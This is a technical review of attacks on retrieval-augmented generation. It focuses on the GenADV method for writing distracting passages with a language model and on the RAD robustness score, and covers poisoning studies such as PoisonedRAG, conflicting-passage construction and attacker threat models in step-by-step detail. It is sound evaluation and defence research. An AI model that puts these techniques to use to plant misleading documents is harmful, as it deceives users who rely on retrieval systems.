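# Misleading Documents Written by Language Models: Attacks on Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Measures of Robustness

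## How a retrieval system answers and where a misleading document enters

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents fetched for a question before answering it. A model on its own answers from parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, which has gaps and stops at a cutoff date. With retrieval, the operator can update the system by updating its document collection, without retraining the model. Google's AI Overviews, Bing and Perplexity work this way, as do company chatbots that answer from internal files. However, the answer now depends on text other people wrote, and anyone who can add text to the collection has some chance of changing the answer. Research on this risk has grown quickly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selected 135 studies that appeared up to April 2026, 64 of them mainly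 about attacks.

### From the question to the answer

A RAG system has a collection of texts, a retriever that scores those texts against the question, and a generator, the language model that writes the answer. Well before anyone asks a question such as "who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", which comes from a standard test set, the operator cuts the collection into passages. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each, and later experiments often reuse their method.

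When the question arrives, the retriever scores the passages. BM25, the older method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. A rare word such as "Nobel" adds more to the score than a common one such as "first". *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022) describes this as token matching with TF-IDF weights, which rise with a word's frequency in the passage and fall with its frequency across the collection. BM25 needs no training, but it cannot match different words that mean the same thing.

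Dense retrieval compares vectors that represent meaning. One neural network turns the question into a list of numbers (768 in Karpukhin and colleagues' system), a second network does the same for each passage, and the score is the dot product of the two lists. Training moves a question's vector closer to the vector of the passage that answers it and further from those of other passages. The retriever can then match a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings to a passage about the "villain" Sauron. On real search queries, Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever placed a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, a dataset whose question writers had the paragraph in front of them and tended to borrow its wording. Some systems rank passages by a weighted sum of the dense and BM25 scores, a hybrid that *A Replication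 Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) also describes.

Neither score measures whether a passage is true, so a false passage that repeats the question's words or stays on its topic can score as well as a true one.

The retriever sends the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k, to the generator. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) set k to five and used ColBERTv2, a dense retriever. Their basic prompt gives the five documents, then an instruction to use them and reply in a single word or term, then the question. The system answered the Nobel question with "Yuval Katzenelson", but the correct answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen.

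Park and Lee write the whole process as p(y|q) = p(y|d,q) p(d|q). The probability of answer y to question q is the probability that the retriever returns the documents d, times the probability that the generator writes y given both q and d. A full version would sum over every possible set of documents, but an ordinary retriever returns the same top five each time for a given question, so only one set contributes to the sum. An attacker's planted passage has to get into d and then change the generator's answer. Even a passage that is retrieved but doesn't sway the generator can do some harm, because it takes up one of the five places and may push out a gold passage, one that contains the correct answer.

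### Question sets and scores

Four question sets recur in this research. The counts below come from Park and Lee, as does the share of questions for which none of the five retrieved passages contained the answer.

| Question set | Where the questions come from | Questions | No answer in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real Google searches, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia | 3,610 | 32% |
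| TriviaQA | Trivia questions and answers from the web | 11,313 | 24% |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions, with answers from the Freebase database | 2,032 | 35% |
| PopQA | A 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues of when to trust a model's memory | 14,267 | 33% |

With ordinary Wikipedia text and no attacker, the retriever failed to find the answer for roughly a quarter to a third of the questions.

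Accuracy in these experiments usually means substring match, which counts a reply as correct if it contains one of the listed answers. Under exact match, which is stricter, a right answer with extra words around it counts as wrong. Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 51.61% on Natural Questions by substring match and 12.19% by exact match. The weakness of substring match is that a reply containing both the right answer and a wrong one counts as correct.

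Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the answer the attacker chose. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) also used substring matching in *PoisonedRAG*, a study of passages planted to produce a chosen answer, and checked it by reading the replies themselves. The automatic count was higher than the manual one in eight of ten comparisons, usually by a few percentage points and at most by eight (96% against 88%). Substring matching is therefore accurate enough to tell a strong attack from a weak one, but not to rank two strong ones.

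ASR and accuracy also don't always change together. If an attack makes the system replace a correct answer with a wrong answer other than the attacker's target, accuracy falls but the attack doesn't count as a success. An attack can also succeed on a question the system was already getting wrong, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Bad retrieval without an attacker

Park and Lee show several failures from their Wikipedia retrieval that occurred without any attempt to mislead the system. Asked for the largest city in Ohio, the system retrieved one passage listing Cincinnati as the state's third-largest city and another listing Dayton as its fourth-largest metropolitan area. It answered "Cincinnati". The answer key lists Cleveland, which is outdated because Columbus is now larger, and neither passage contains that answer. Park and Lee define a question as unanswerable if none of the top-k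 documents contains the answer string. The system should abstain from answering such questions.

In the Nobel case, the problem came from distracting passages, which are related to the question and may mislead the generator, but do not answer it. The first passage was about a 2012 competition whose first prize went to a teenager, Yuval Katzenelson. Another mentioned Werner Heisenberg's 1932 Nobel Prize in Physics. Both can be true, and neither contradicts the fact that Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Here the generator should ignore them and use whatever else the retriever found.

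Conflicting passages give different answers to the same question. One system was asked how many countries are in OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. One passage gave 15 as of June 2018 and another gave 14 as of May 2017. The system replied "15", which is wrong according to the answer key, although it was the more recent figure. Park and Lee hold that a system should report such a conflict, because it has no sure way to tell which document is right. That looks too strict when each passage has a date, since a careful reader would give the later figure, or both. In another of their cases, one passage describes a "Scotch bonnet" as a sea snail and the other as a chilli pepper, and both are correct.

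The labels overlap. A single passage can distract, a conflict requires at least two passages, and unanswerability is a property of the whole retrieved set. Park and Lee present the Ohio case as one of distraction, and that label also fits.

An attacker can cause any of these on purpose. A poisoned passage is one that an attacker plants so that the retriever returns it and the generator gives the answer the attacker chose. It normally conflicts with the gold passage, because it has to supply that answer. GenADV, Park and Lee's own attack, generates distracting passages instead.

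A misleading passage differs from a prompt injection, in which a document carries a hidden command telling the model what to output. The misleading passage contains only claims, so it works on a generator that answers from the documents as the operator intends, whereas an injected command works only if the generator treats part of a document as an order. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a planted document may serve as false evidence or as a carrier of instructions. The defences differ because a false statement written as plain encyclopaedic prose contains no instruction to detect, so it would escape the earlier detectors that Zou and colleagues cite as catching injected instructions with few false alarms.

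### Who can add a document, and what they know

Zou and colleagues consider three kinds of attacker: a person who edits Wikipedia, a person who posts fake news or runs a website that the system draws on, and an insider who can write to a company's private collection. They cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

In all three cases, they assume the attacker knows the target question and picks the false answer, but cannot read the collection or query the generator. In their white-box setting, the attacker also has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a public retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. In their black-box setting, the attacker cannot inspect or query the retriever.

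Tran and colleagues call the general assumption "insert-only" access, meaning that the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete the existing ones. This assumption fits the web publisher best. A Wikipedia editor can read the whole encyclopaedia and rewrite parts of it, and an insider may well have similar rights, so results under insert-only access could understate what those two attackers can do.

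Papers also differ in what they mean by "black-box". For Tran and colleagues, a black-box attacker can send questions to the retriever and study the ranking it returns, which is much more access than Zou and colleagues allow. Gray-box settings fall between black-box and white-box, and give the attacker some extra information, such as the generator's token probabilities.

An attacker who knows the exact wording of a question can write a passage for it, but one who knows only the subject has to cover whatever people may ask. Xu and colleagues count 31 of their 64 attack studies as aiming beyond a fixed list of known targets, though some of those try to extract private data rather than change answers. Only 2 of the 56 defence studies protect against these broader attacks.

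### Attacks before GenADV

Researchers studied misleading text before RAG systems were common. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used SQuAD, where a system receives one paragraph that is certain to contain the answer. They appended a sentence to the paragraph that looked like an answer to the question but was about something else. They altered key words in the question, made up an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement, whose grammar crowdworkers then corrected. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence was about a Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

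Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the true answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The lower score is based on the most damaging of up to five sentences for each question. With one sentence picked at random, a strong model of the time still fell from 80.0 to 46.9. Human readers fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 because they noticed that the sentence was about something else, which the models generally failed to do.

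Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, put the false text into the collection that automated fact checkers search. These systems retrieve evidence for a claim and then label the claim supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For each claim, they used GROVER, a language model trained to imitate news articles, to write ten articles with the claim as the title. One checker's accuracy on FEVER, a set of claims to verify against Wikipedia, fell from 73.05% to 28.59%. When the attack was limited to one poisoned sentence per claim, accuracy still fell to 34.80%.

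GROVER's articles reduced accuracy from 74.03% to 39.63% on claims that Wikipedia refutes, and from 72.07% to 17.54% on claims for which Wikipedia has too little evidence either way, so even a little competing evidence seems to help. When Du and colleagues used existing online text instead of the generated articles, accuracy barely changed, to 70.44%. The checker's sentence retriever rarely selected that text, which suggests that much of the generated articles' effect came from being written for the exact claim.

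Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, brought the same idea to question answering. They took a million Wikipedia paragraphs and added false versions of real passages, some by crowdworkers and some by a model that blanked out names and phrases and filled in different ones. Their best answering model had an exact match of 62.30% on the clean collection and 58.16% after the human-written fakes went in. When the fakes replaced the very answers to the test questions, it dropped to 29.52%. (There were about five times as many of these targeted fakes, so aim does not explain the whole gap.)

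Part of this loss occurred because fake passages displaced true ones from the search results. BM25 had ranked the true passage in its top five for 75.97% of questions, but this fell to 45.70% after the targeted attack. Using ColBERTv2, a better retriever, did not prevent the loss. Its exact match score was higher than BM25's before the attack, at 67.54%, but lower afterward, at 28.93%, perhaps because a retriever that is good at finding relevant text is also good at finding relevant fakes.

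Human readers also did badly, reaching 69.13% exact match when given the real passage and three fakes, compared with 86.57% when the other three passages were unrelated. This drop is much larger than the one Jia and Liang found, probably because the fakes contradict the real passage instead of just distracting from it. A reader can see that a sentence is about another game, but when two fluent passages disagree about a date, the text alone may not show which is right.

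Pan and colleagues made fake passages by rewriting real ones, and Jia and Liang needed crowdworkers to fix their sentences. GenADV starts from only the question and its answer, without real passages or crowdworkers.

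## How GenADV writes a misleading passage

GenADV (Generative model-based ADVersarial attack) makes three short requests to a language model for each question. Park and Lee built it for systems that read several retrieved passages, where nobody knows in advance which passage will contain the answer. They kept the word-swapping of earlier attacks because a sentence with new names stays close in meaning to the original, but they let the model choose the wording.

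### The answer sentence

In the first request, Park and Lee give the model a question with its correct answer and ask for one realistic sentence that includes the answer. The model is gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, which OpenAI released in January 2024. For the question about the first Nobel Prize in physics, it wrote, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen was awarded the first Nobel Prize in Physics."

GenADV then uses spaCy, an open-source library for processing text, to find the named entities in the sentence, such as people, places, organisations and prizes. It discards any sentence with fewer than two entities.

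In "Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone", the only entity to replace is the answer, so the new sentence would credit the telephone to someone else and contradict the gold passage. "Cleveland is the largest city in Ohio" has two entities, so the model can replace both and write that Detroit is the largest city in Michigan, which is true and has no bearing on Ohio.

Counting entities is a rough way to prevent contradictions, though. The spaCy model also labels dates, quantities and ordinals as entities, and Park and Lee don't mention leaving those out. "Bell patented the telephone in 1876" would therefore pass because it contains a person and a year. Replacing both still produces a conflicting claim about the telephone, because "telephone" is a common noun and isn't replaced.

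### The swap

In the second request, Park and Lee give the model the answer sentence and the list of entities. The model must replace each entity with another of the same type, stay as close to the original meaning as it can without repeating it, and keep the sentence factually accurate. In the Nobel example, it wrote "Jesse Douglas was the first recipient of the Fields Medal". This sentence names a different person and a mathematics prize instead of a physics prize, but it keeps the word "first" and the idea of receiving an award. A generator could therefore use it to answer the question about the Nobel Prize.

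Two checks follow. The first removes any sentence that contains the answer string, here "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". A string check misses variants of a name, so a sentence about "W. C. Röntgen" would get through. The second check therefore compares the new sentence with the original in meaning. Park and Lee convert both into vectors with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model made for comparing sentences, and remove the new sentence if the cosine similarity is 0.8 or higher. For two sentence vectors a and b,

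cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and is close to 0 when the sentences have little in common. A sentence whose only change is to abbreviate Röntgen's name should score well above 0.8.

The limit probably excludes some of the most misleading passages GenADV could write. "Jacobus van 't Hoff was awarded the first Nobel Prize in Chemistry" is true, does not answer the question about physics, and is more misleading than a sentence about the Fields Medal. But it shares most of its words with the original, so it could easily score above the limit. Park and Lee don't explain why they chose 0.8. They also set no lower limit, so only the instruction to stay close in meaning keeps the model on the subject.

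### The supporting passage

In the third request, the model receives the new sentence as a claim and has to support it with a concise, factual passage of 50 to 100 words in the style of Wikipedia. The real passages in the collection have a similar tone and length, so the generated one does not stand out. In the example, the model introduces Douglas as an American mathematician and then describes how he received the first Fields Medal in 1936, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Oslo, for work on the Plateau problem, which is about surfaces of least area.

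Park and Lee search this passage for the answer string as well. The model's prompt no longer includes the question at this point, but the model may still mention the answer as background. If the answer is Cleveland, a passage about Detroit might compare the two cities. The added document would then contain the answer, and an unanswerable example would become answerable. The check may also remove harmless passages when the answer is short, because a plain text search for "14" also matches "1914".

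### Accurate by instruction

Park and Lee ask for accuracy in both the rewritten sentence and the passage. This helps keep the passage from addressing the question. Röntgen alone received the first Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, so a true sentence about a different first prizewinner has to be about a different prize. GenADV is therefore meant to produce off-target text, which doesn't have to be false.

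A fact checker that verified each statement would have no reason to reject such a passage, and a Wikipedia editor would have no reason to delete it. The writing model also doesn't have to comply with a request for a falsehood. Other researchers make that request openly. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that search the web, asks the writing model for a fake search result with a credible answer that differs from the correct one. That request produces a conflicting passage, so the study's success rates would be little evidence of how well GenADV works.

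However, no step in GenADV checks whether the text is true. Even the published example is slightly wrong, since Douglas and Lars Ahlfors both received Fields Medals in 1936, the first year of the award. If the rewritten sentence is false, the third request adds to the error by asking the model to support it with further details. Some GenADV passages therefore probably contain false claims, although most of these are likely to concern something other than the question.

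### Changing only the answer

Park and Lee's second procedure produces conflicting passages on purpose. It starts from the same kind of answer sentence but replaces only the answer. For the Nobel question, it might produce a sentence in which Philipp Lenard, another German physicist, wins the first Nobel Prize in Physics. A language model then writes a passage supporting the new sentence.

The method comes from a 2023 study by Xie and colleagues, who replaced the answer with a random entity of the same type. Park and Lee wanted a replacement similar to the true answer, because they expected a retriever to return text resembling that answer. They extracted every entity from WikiText-103, a large set of Wikipedia articles, as candidates and compared each one with the answer using spaCy's word vectors. They excluded candidates with a cosine similarity above 0.8, to avoid replacing a name with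 another name for the same thing.

| | GenADV | Conflicting passage |
|---|---|---|
| What changes in the answer sentence | The named entities, at least two | Only the answer |
| Source of the replacement | The language model's own choice | A pool of entities from Wikipedia articles |
| Similarity check | New sentence against the original, below 0.8 | New entity against the answer, 0.8 or lower |
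| Nobel example | Jesse Douglas and the Fields Medal | Philipp Lenard and the Nobel Prize in Physics (an illustration) |
| Intended content | True, but about something else | A wrong answer to the question |
| Correct response by the generator | Ignore the passage | Report the conflict, or keep the right answer |

This procedure doesn't suit every question either, since it needs an answer with a recognisable type, such as a person or a date. Park and Lee don't state how many questions received a conflicting passage, but their accuracy figures make it possible to work this out. They give one figure for answerable questions with a conflicting passage, one for those without, and one for both groups together. The combined figure is a weighted average of the other two. For the Mistral model on Natural Questions, with w as the share of questions that received a conflicting passage:

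48.68 = 35.88w + 66.63(1 − w)

This gives w ≈ 0.58, as do the figures for Orca2, another of their models. The same calculation gives shares of about 40% on TriviaQA, 64% on WebQuestions and 74% on PopQA. It isn't clear whether the remaining questions failed a filter or Park and Lee set them aside for comparison.

The same group also used generated passages to help models notice conflicts. In *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2024) placed worked examples in the prompt, some of which paired a real passage with a generated one that contradicted it. Their way of generating passages differs from GenADV's in a few details. They replaced the answer with another entity of the same type, without requiring the two to be similar, and removed any passage that still contained the correct answer. They also told the writing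 model that the text was for research and that it was allowed to contradict the facts, which GenADV does not need to do.

GenADV's first request includes an instruction to write the sentence as given, even if the answer seems wrong. This is sensible because the model might otherwise correct an outdated answer, such as "Cleveland" for Ohio's largest city, and spoil the later steps.

Park and colleagues then tested whether a generator would report a conflict when one of its documents contradicted the others. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reported 10.67% of the conflicts with no examples, 24.38% with five ordinary question-and-answer examples, and 35.17% when two of the five examples showed a conflict. Even then, it missed nearly two thirds of the conflicts. They used Llama 3 to write the examples and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 to write the test passages, so the gain can't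 come from recognising the style of a single writing model.

### What human readers made of the passages

To check GenADV's output, Park and Lee drew 25 passages at random from each of the four question sets. They recruited ten raters with good but non-native English. Two raters scored each passage from 1 to 3 on three criteria, and Park and Lee averaged the two ratings. The raters did not know the purpose of the exercise or that a model had written the passages.

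| Criterion | A score of 1 means | A score of 3 means | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Awkward, with poor flow | Natural and smooth | 2.83 |
| Similarity | Unrelated to the question's topic | Mostly about the question's topic | 2.24 |
| Relevance | No way to infer the correct answer | The reader can infer the correct answer | 1.14 |

A good distracting passage should score high on the first two criteria and low on relevance. The passages clearly read well, and they rarely reveal the answer. Since the average relevance score over 100 passages was 1.14, about seven could have scored the maximum of 3 if all the others scored 1, and fewer if some scored 2.

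The similarity score, 2.24, is less impressive. On the raters' scale, a 2 meant that some of the content or words related to the question's topic. Park and Lee describe the added document as "semantically very similar to the question", which seems too strong for the average passage. The Fields Medal text, for example, is about a first prize but in a different subject.

The criteria also can't show whether the two-entity filter worked. If GenADV produced a passage in which Lenard won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, it would score 3 for similarity because it is about the right prize, and 1 for relevance because nobody could infer Röntgen from it. It would look like an ideal distracting passage even though it is a conflicting one. Without a count of such passages, we can't rule out that some of the accuracy loss from GenADV is due to contradictions instead of distraction. Asking the raters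 whether each passage offers a different answer could have settled this.

The raters did not check whether the passages were true or try to answer the questions themselves. Jia and Liang did test human readers on their altered paragraphs, and the readers' scores fell by only a few points. GenADV was not tested this way, so the study does not show how much its passages would lower a careful reader's score.

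Park and Lee checked the conflicting passages by hand, again with 25 from each question set. Of the 100 passages, 83 clearly contradicted the original answer and one did not contradict it. The other 16 were uncertain because they did not bear on the question or gave no clear answer. If about one passage in six contains no clear conflict, even a perfect generator would score well below 100% on any test that requires it to report a conflict. With a sample of 100, the true share of clear conflicts could be about seven points higher or lower than 83%.

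### Limits of the procedure

Park and Lee insert the finished passage at a random position among the five retrieved documents. They never add it to the collection, so their experiments don't test whether a retriever would return it. Retrieval seems unlikely in the Nobel example, because the published opening of the passage contains neither "Nobel" nor "physics", and the passage would have to outscore millions of others, many of them about the Nobel Prize. An attacker using GenADV on a live system would need a separate method to get the passage retrieved.

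The experiments remove the attacker's main difficulty, but they also leave out some of the harm. The generator reads six documents, the original five and the new one, so the added passage never pushes out a gold passage as it could in a real system.

GenADV also writes only one passage for each question and does not test whether it misleads the generator. An attacker who wrote several passages and kept the most damaging one, as Jia and Liang did with their added sentences, would probably do better. But because GenADV does not tailor its passages to a particular generator, researchers can compare models on the same text, and differences in score reflect the models rather than the effort spent attacking each one.

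GenADV also gives its user no control over the wrong answer. Attack success rate requires a target answer, so Park and Lee needed a different measure, the RAD score. The procedure needs the correct answer as an input. These limits make GenADV more useful to a developer testing a system on questions with known answers than to someone who wants the public to believe a particular claim.

The entity filter limits which questions the results cover. "What is a Scotch bonnet?" has the answer "chilli pepper", and a natural answer sentence may contain no named entity. Questions about definitions, causes and instructions are likely to be removed for the same reason, while questions about people, places, prizes and dates remain. The findings therefore apply to short factual questions with names in them, and creating distractors for questions about how or why something happens would require another method.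 Park and Lee don't report how many questions each filter removed.

One model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, wrote all the GenADV passages at its default settings. At those settings the model picks its words partly at random, so anyone who repeats the procedure will get different passages, although Park and Lee released their code and data for reuse. The model is weak by 2026 standards, and it isn't clear how much a stronger one would change the results. A stronger model should make fewer factual mistakes, so its passages would follow the instructions more closely. It should also find closer substitutes, such as van 't Hoff's chemistry prize in place of the Fields Medal. Those would probably distract a generator more, but the similarity check would also reject more of them unless someone raised the 0.8 limit.

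## The RAD score and what it showed

Because GenADV has no target answer, Park and Lee count how many right answers a system loses when it reads one more document. They call the score Robustness under Additional Document (RAD).

### Counting the answers that survive

The tester first runs the system on every question with its usual five documents. The questions it answers correctly form a set called ARA, from "Accurate set of Retrieval Augmentation". The tester then adds one document to the five and runs those questions again. ARA-Add is the part of ARA that the system still answers correctly. With each name standing for the number of questions in the set,

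RAD = 100 × ARA-Add / ARA

Suppose a system answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly. After the tester adds a document to each question, 336 of those 400 answers are still right and 64 are now wrong, so RAD is 84. The added documents also turn 20 of the 600 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy therefore falls only from 40% to 35.6%, because the 20 new right answers offset part of the loss of 64.

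If A is the accuracy before the addition and g is the share of wrong answers that the new document repairs, then

accuracy afterwards = A × RAD/100 + (1 − A) × g

In the example, this is 0.40 × 0.84 + 0.60 × 0.033, or about 0.356. Accuracy falls less than RAD because a system that starts at 40% can lose at most 40 points, and because the repaired answers offset some of the losses.

### One extra document

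Park and Lee tested models that are now old. Five were open models with about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Mistral, Orca 2, Qwen1.5 and Gemma. The other three were larger versions of Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (72 billion), and the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. ColBERTv2 retrieved the five Wikipedia passages. The models used greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely next word, so a changed answer should come from the changed documents and not from chance.

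They compared three kinds of added document: the GenADV passage, a random passage from the documents retrieved for another question, and the sixth-ranked passage for the same question, which the system would have read if k had been six.

GenADV gave the lowest RAD for every model on every question set. Gemma scored 83.77 on Natural Questions and 83.99 on PopQA, so a single passage cost it about 16 of every 100 right answers. (The paper's text rounds this to 17.)

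On Natural Questions, the sixth-ranked passage did more harm than a random passage in five of seven models, although Park and Lee had expected it to leave RAD close to 100. A sixth-ranked passage is usually on the right topic, which makes it harder to ignore than a passage about something else. The Nobel Prize answer, "Yuval Katzenelson", came about in the same way.

They conclude from this that retrieving more documents may do little to improve a system, but RAD can't support that conclusion. When the top five passages lack the answer, the sixth must sometimes supply it. Most of those gains would be on questions outside ARA, where RAD doesn't count them. Comparing plain accuracy with five passages and with six would show whether the sixth helps on balance.

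The baseline runs show that retrieval can lower accuracy even without an attacker. On WebQuestions, five retrieved passages lowered the accuracy of the large Qwen1.5 from 43.21% to 42.27%, though on Natural Questions they raised GPT-4o-mini's from 29.73% to 41.16%.

### When no document contains the answer

A distracting passage may do more damage when there is no gold passage. To test this, Park and Lee told the models to write "unanswerable" if they couldn't find the answer in the documents, and made that the correct reply for every unanswerable example.

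Most models rarely abstained, even with no added document. On the unanswerable examples in Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 abstained 2.8% of the time and gave a wrong answer 95.79% of the time. GPT-4o-mini abstained 44.08% of the time, gave a wrong answer 53.90% of the time, and matched the answer key 2.02% of the time, presumably from memory. Outdated entries in the answer key may slightly inflate the wrong-answer rates.

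A high abstention rate can also mean a model abstains too readily. Gemma had the highest rate, at 52.41%, but it also wrote "unanswerable" for 28.59% of the questions whose answer was in the documents. Llama 2 did so for only 0.7% of them.

Park and Lee then split the replies that were correct under this instruction into answerable and unanswerable examples and calculated RAD for each group. They left out the small Llama 2 because it had fewer than 30 correct abstentions. The results for Natural Questions were as follows.

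| Model | Correct abstentions on unanswerable examples (%) | RAD, answerable: GenADV | RAD, answerable: random | RAD, unanswerable: GenADV | RAD, unanswerable: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11.04 | 89.26 | 94.84 | 49.25 | 74.63 |
| Orca 2 7B | 11.92 | 89.15 | 94.57 | 44.44 | 69.44 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 25.68 | 86.35 | 92.73 | 64.86 | 89.86 |
| Gemma 7B | 52.41 | 78.54 | 90.83 | 83.15 | 94.14 |
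| Qwen1.5 72B | 28.75 | 91.45 | 96.76 | 69.41 | 88.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 17.44 | 91.24 | 94.88 | 68.42 | 85.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.08 | 90.94 | 97.34 | 84.58 | 92.89 |

After a GenADV passage was added, Mistral kept 89.26% of its right answers to answerable questions but only 49.25% of its correct abstentions on unanswerable ones. With a random passage, the baseline for comparison, it still lost about a quarter of its correct abstentions. Subtracting the GenADV score from the random score gives the loss caused by the passage's content, which is 5.6 points on answerable questions and 25.4 points on unanswerable ones. In both groups, roughly half of Mistral's total loss would have happened with any added text.

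GPT-4o-mini was much steadier. The same subtraction gives 6.4 points on answerable questions and 8.3 on unanswerable ones. The gap between the two question types was larger on TriviaQA, at 4.5 and 12.4 points respectively.

Park and Lee state that the attack hurt every model more on unanswerable examples, but Gemma was an exception on Natural Questions. It scored 83.15 on unanswerable examples and 78.54 on answerable ones, and lost 11.0 and 12.3 points respectively. Park and Lee mention Gemma's relative robustness on this dataset but don't withdraw the general statement. On TriviaQA, Gemma followed the usual pattern.

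Gemma's tendency to abstain probably explains the exception. A model that abstains readily tends to repeat "unanswerable" after reading another unhelpful passage, and also to switch from a right answer to "unanswerable". The rest of the table fits this explanation fairly well. Mistral and Orca 2 abstained least and kept the smallest shares of their abstentions, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemma abstained most and kept the largest.

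This weakens Park and Lee's explanation that confirming the absence of an answer is harder than finding one. That may be true, but a model that abstains on only 11% of the unanswerable examples may have been close to answering many of the ones where it abstained. A slight influence, even from an unrelated passage, would then be enough to change its reply.

Under either explanation, an attacker who adds a distracting passage on a topic the collection covers badly will probably do more harm than one who targets a well-covered topic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports a similar result for health questions, where adversarial documents did substantial damage but systems could stay robust when the retrieved set also contained helpful evidence.

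Models seldom fell back on memory when the documents were useless. With no documents, Mistral answered 33.55% of Natural Questions correctly. With five passages that lacked the answer, and the ordinary instruction instead of the one about abstaining, it answered 4.82% correctly. The comparison exaggerates the effect because questions for which the retriever fails to find the answer are likely to be harder for the model too. However, *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a study of a small RAG system whose passages the experimenters corrupted after retrieval, found the same behaviour more clearly. Its model had an instruction to answer only from the retrieved text. With off-topic passages, it abstained on all 147 runs, including on questions it clearly could have answered from memory, and it scored higher with no passages than with clean ones.

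### When a document contradicts the others

Park and Lee ran a further test with their conflicting passages, which support a wrong answer to the question itself. They added one conflicting passage to the five documents and sorted the replies by whether the system kept its right answer, switched to the answer in the conflicting passage, or gave some other reply. The share of right answers kept is the RAD score with a conflicting document. In a separate run, they told the models to reply "conflict" if the documents contained different answers. The last column shows how often the models did so when there was a conflicting passage. All figures are percentages for Natural Questions.

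| Model | Kept the right answer | Switched to the planted answer | Gave another reply | Reported the conflict when told to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.34 | 25.61 | 6.05 | 35.88 |
| Orca 2 7B | 69.36 | 23.63 | 7.01 | 0.35 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 66.45 | 24.36 | 9.19 | 9.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.92 | 13.23 | 10.88 | 5.27 |
| Gemma 7B | 57.88 | 33.45 | 8.67 | 34.00 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 82.64 | 12.37 | 4.99 | 6.66 |
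| Llama 2 70B | 74.02 | 18.56 | 7.42 | 20.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.84 | 16.14 | 9.02 | 11.52 |

Conflicting passages did far more damage than distracting ones. Gemma lost 42 of every 100 right answers when given a conflicting passage, compared with 16 when given a GenADV passage. The two figures may come from somewhat different questions, since each procedure discards the questions it can't handle, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

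The large Qwen1.5 kept the most, at 82.64%. The paper's text reports Llama 2's 75.92% as the highest, but that is true only among the small models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept slightly less than the small one, so size did not help consistently. Every model kept more on TriviaQA, from 63.11% for Gemma to 90.50% for the large Qwen1.5. Models answer more TriviaQA questions correctly without documents, so memory may have helped them resist, although the retriever also finds the answer more often on that set.

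Resisting a conflicting passage and detecting the conflict seem to be separate abilities. Gemma switched answers most often, yet it was one of the two best models at reporting a conflict. The large Qwen1.5 resisted best but reported only 6.66% of conflicts. An operator who chose it for its high RAD would get a system that usually answers correctly but almost never warns the reader about a contradiction in its documents.

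Mistral had the highest detection rate on any question set, 52.42% on PopQA. About one in six conflicting passages was unclear, which is far too few to explain a rate as low as GPT-4o-mini's 11.52% on Natural Questions.

The test can also penalise a model for correctly reporting a conflict. Some questions without a planted passage have real conflicts among their retrieved documents, as the OPEC question did, but Park and Lee would count a report of one as an error because the expected reply was the original answer. Accuracy on the questions without a planted passage, which was 47.86% for GPT-4o-mini, therefore doesn't distinguish false alarms from correct reports of conflict.

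### What the score leaves out

RAD records only losses, which is reasonable for an attack meant to do damage but can mislead when the added document might help. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before test questions and found that some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose by 8.5 points. A score like RAD would have counted only the answers the model lost, and average accuracy alone would have hidden those losses, so testers should publish the number of answers lost and the number gained.

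Each model's RAD score also covers only questions that the model answered correctly before the attack, so two models are scored on different sets of questions. With retrieval, Mistral answered 51.61% of Natural Questions correctly and the small Llama 2 answered 34.90%. Llama 2 kept 75.92% of its correct answers when given a conflicting passage and Mistral kept 68.34%, so Llama 2 has the higher score. If those rates held for all of their correct answers, Mistral would still answer more questions correctly after the attack, 35.3% (68.34% of 51.61%) compared with 26.5% (75.92% of 34.90%) for Llama 2. A weak model can score well because the few questions it answers correctly tend to be easy ones, with several passages in agreement. One remedy is to compare two models only on the questions that both answered correctly at first.

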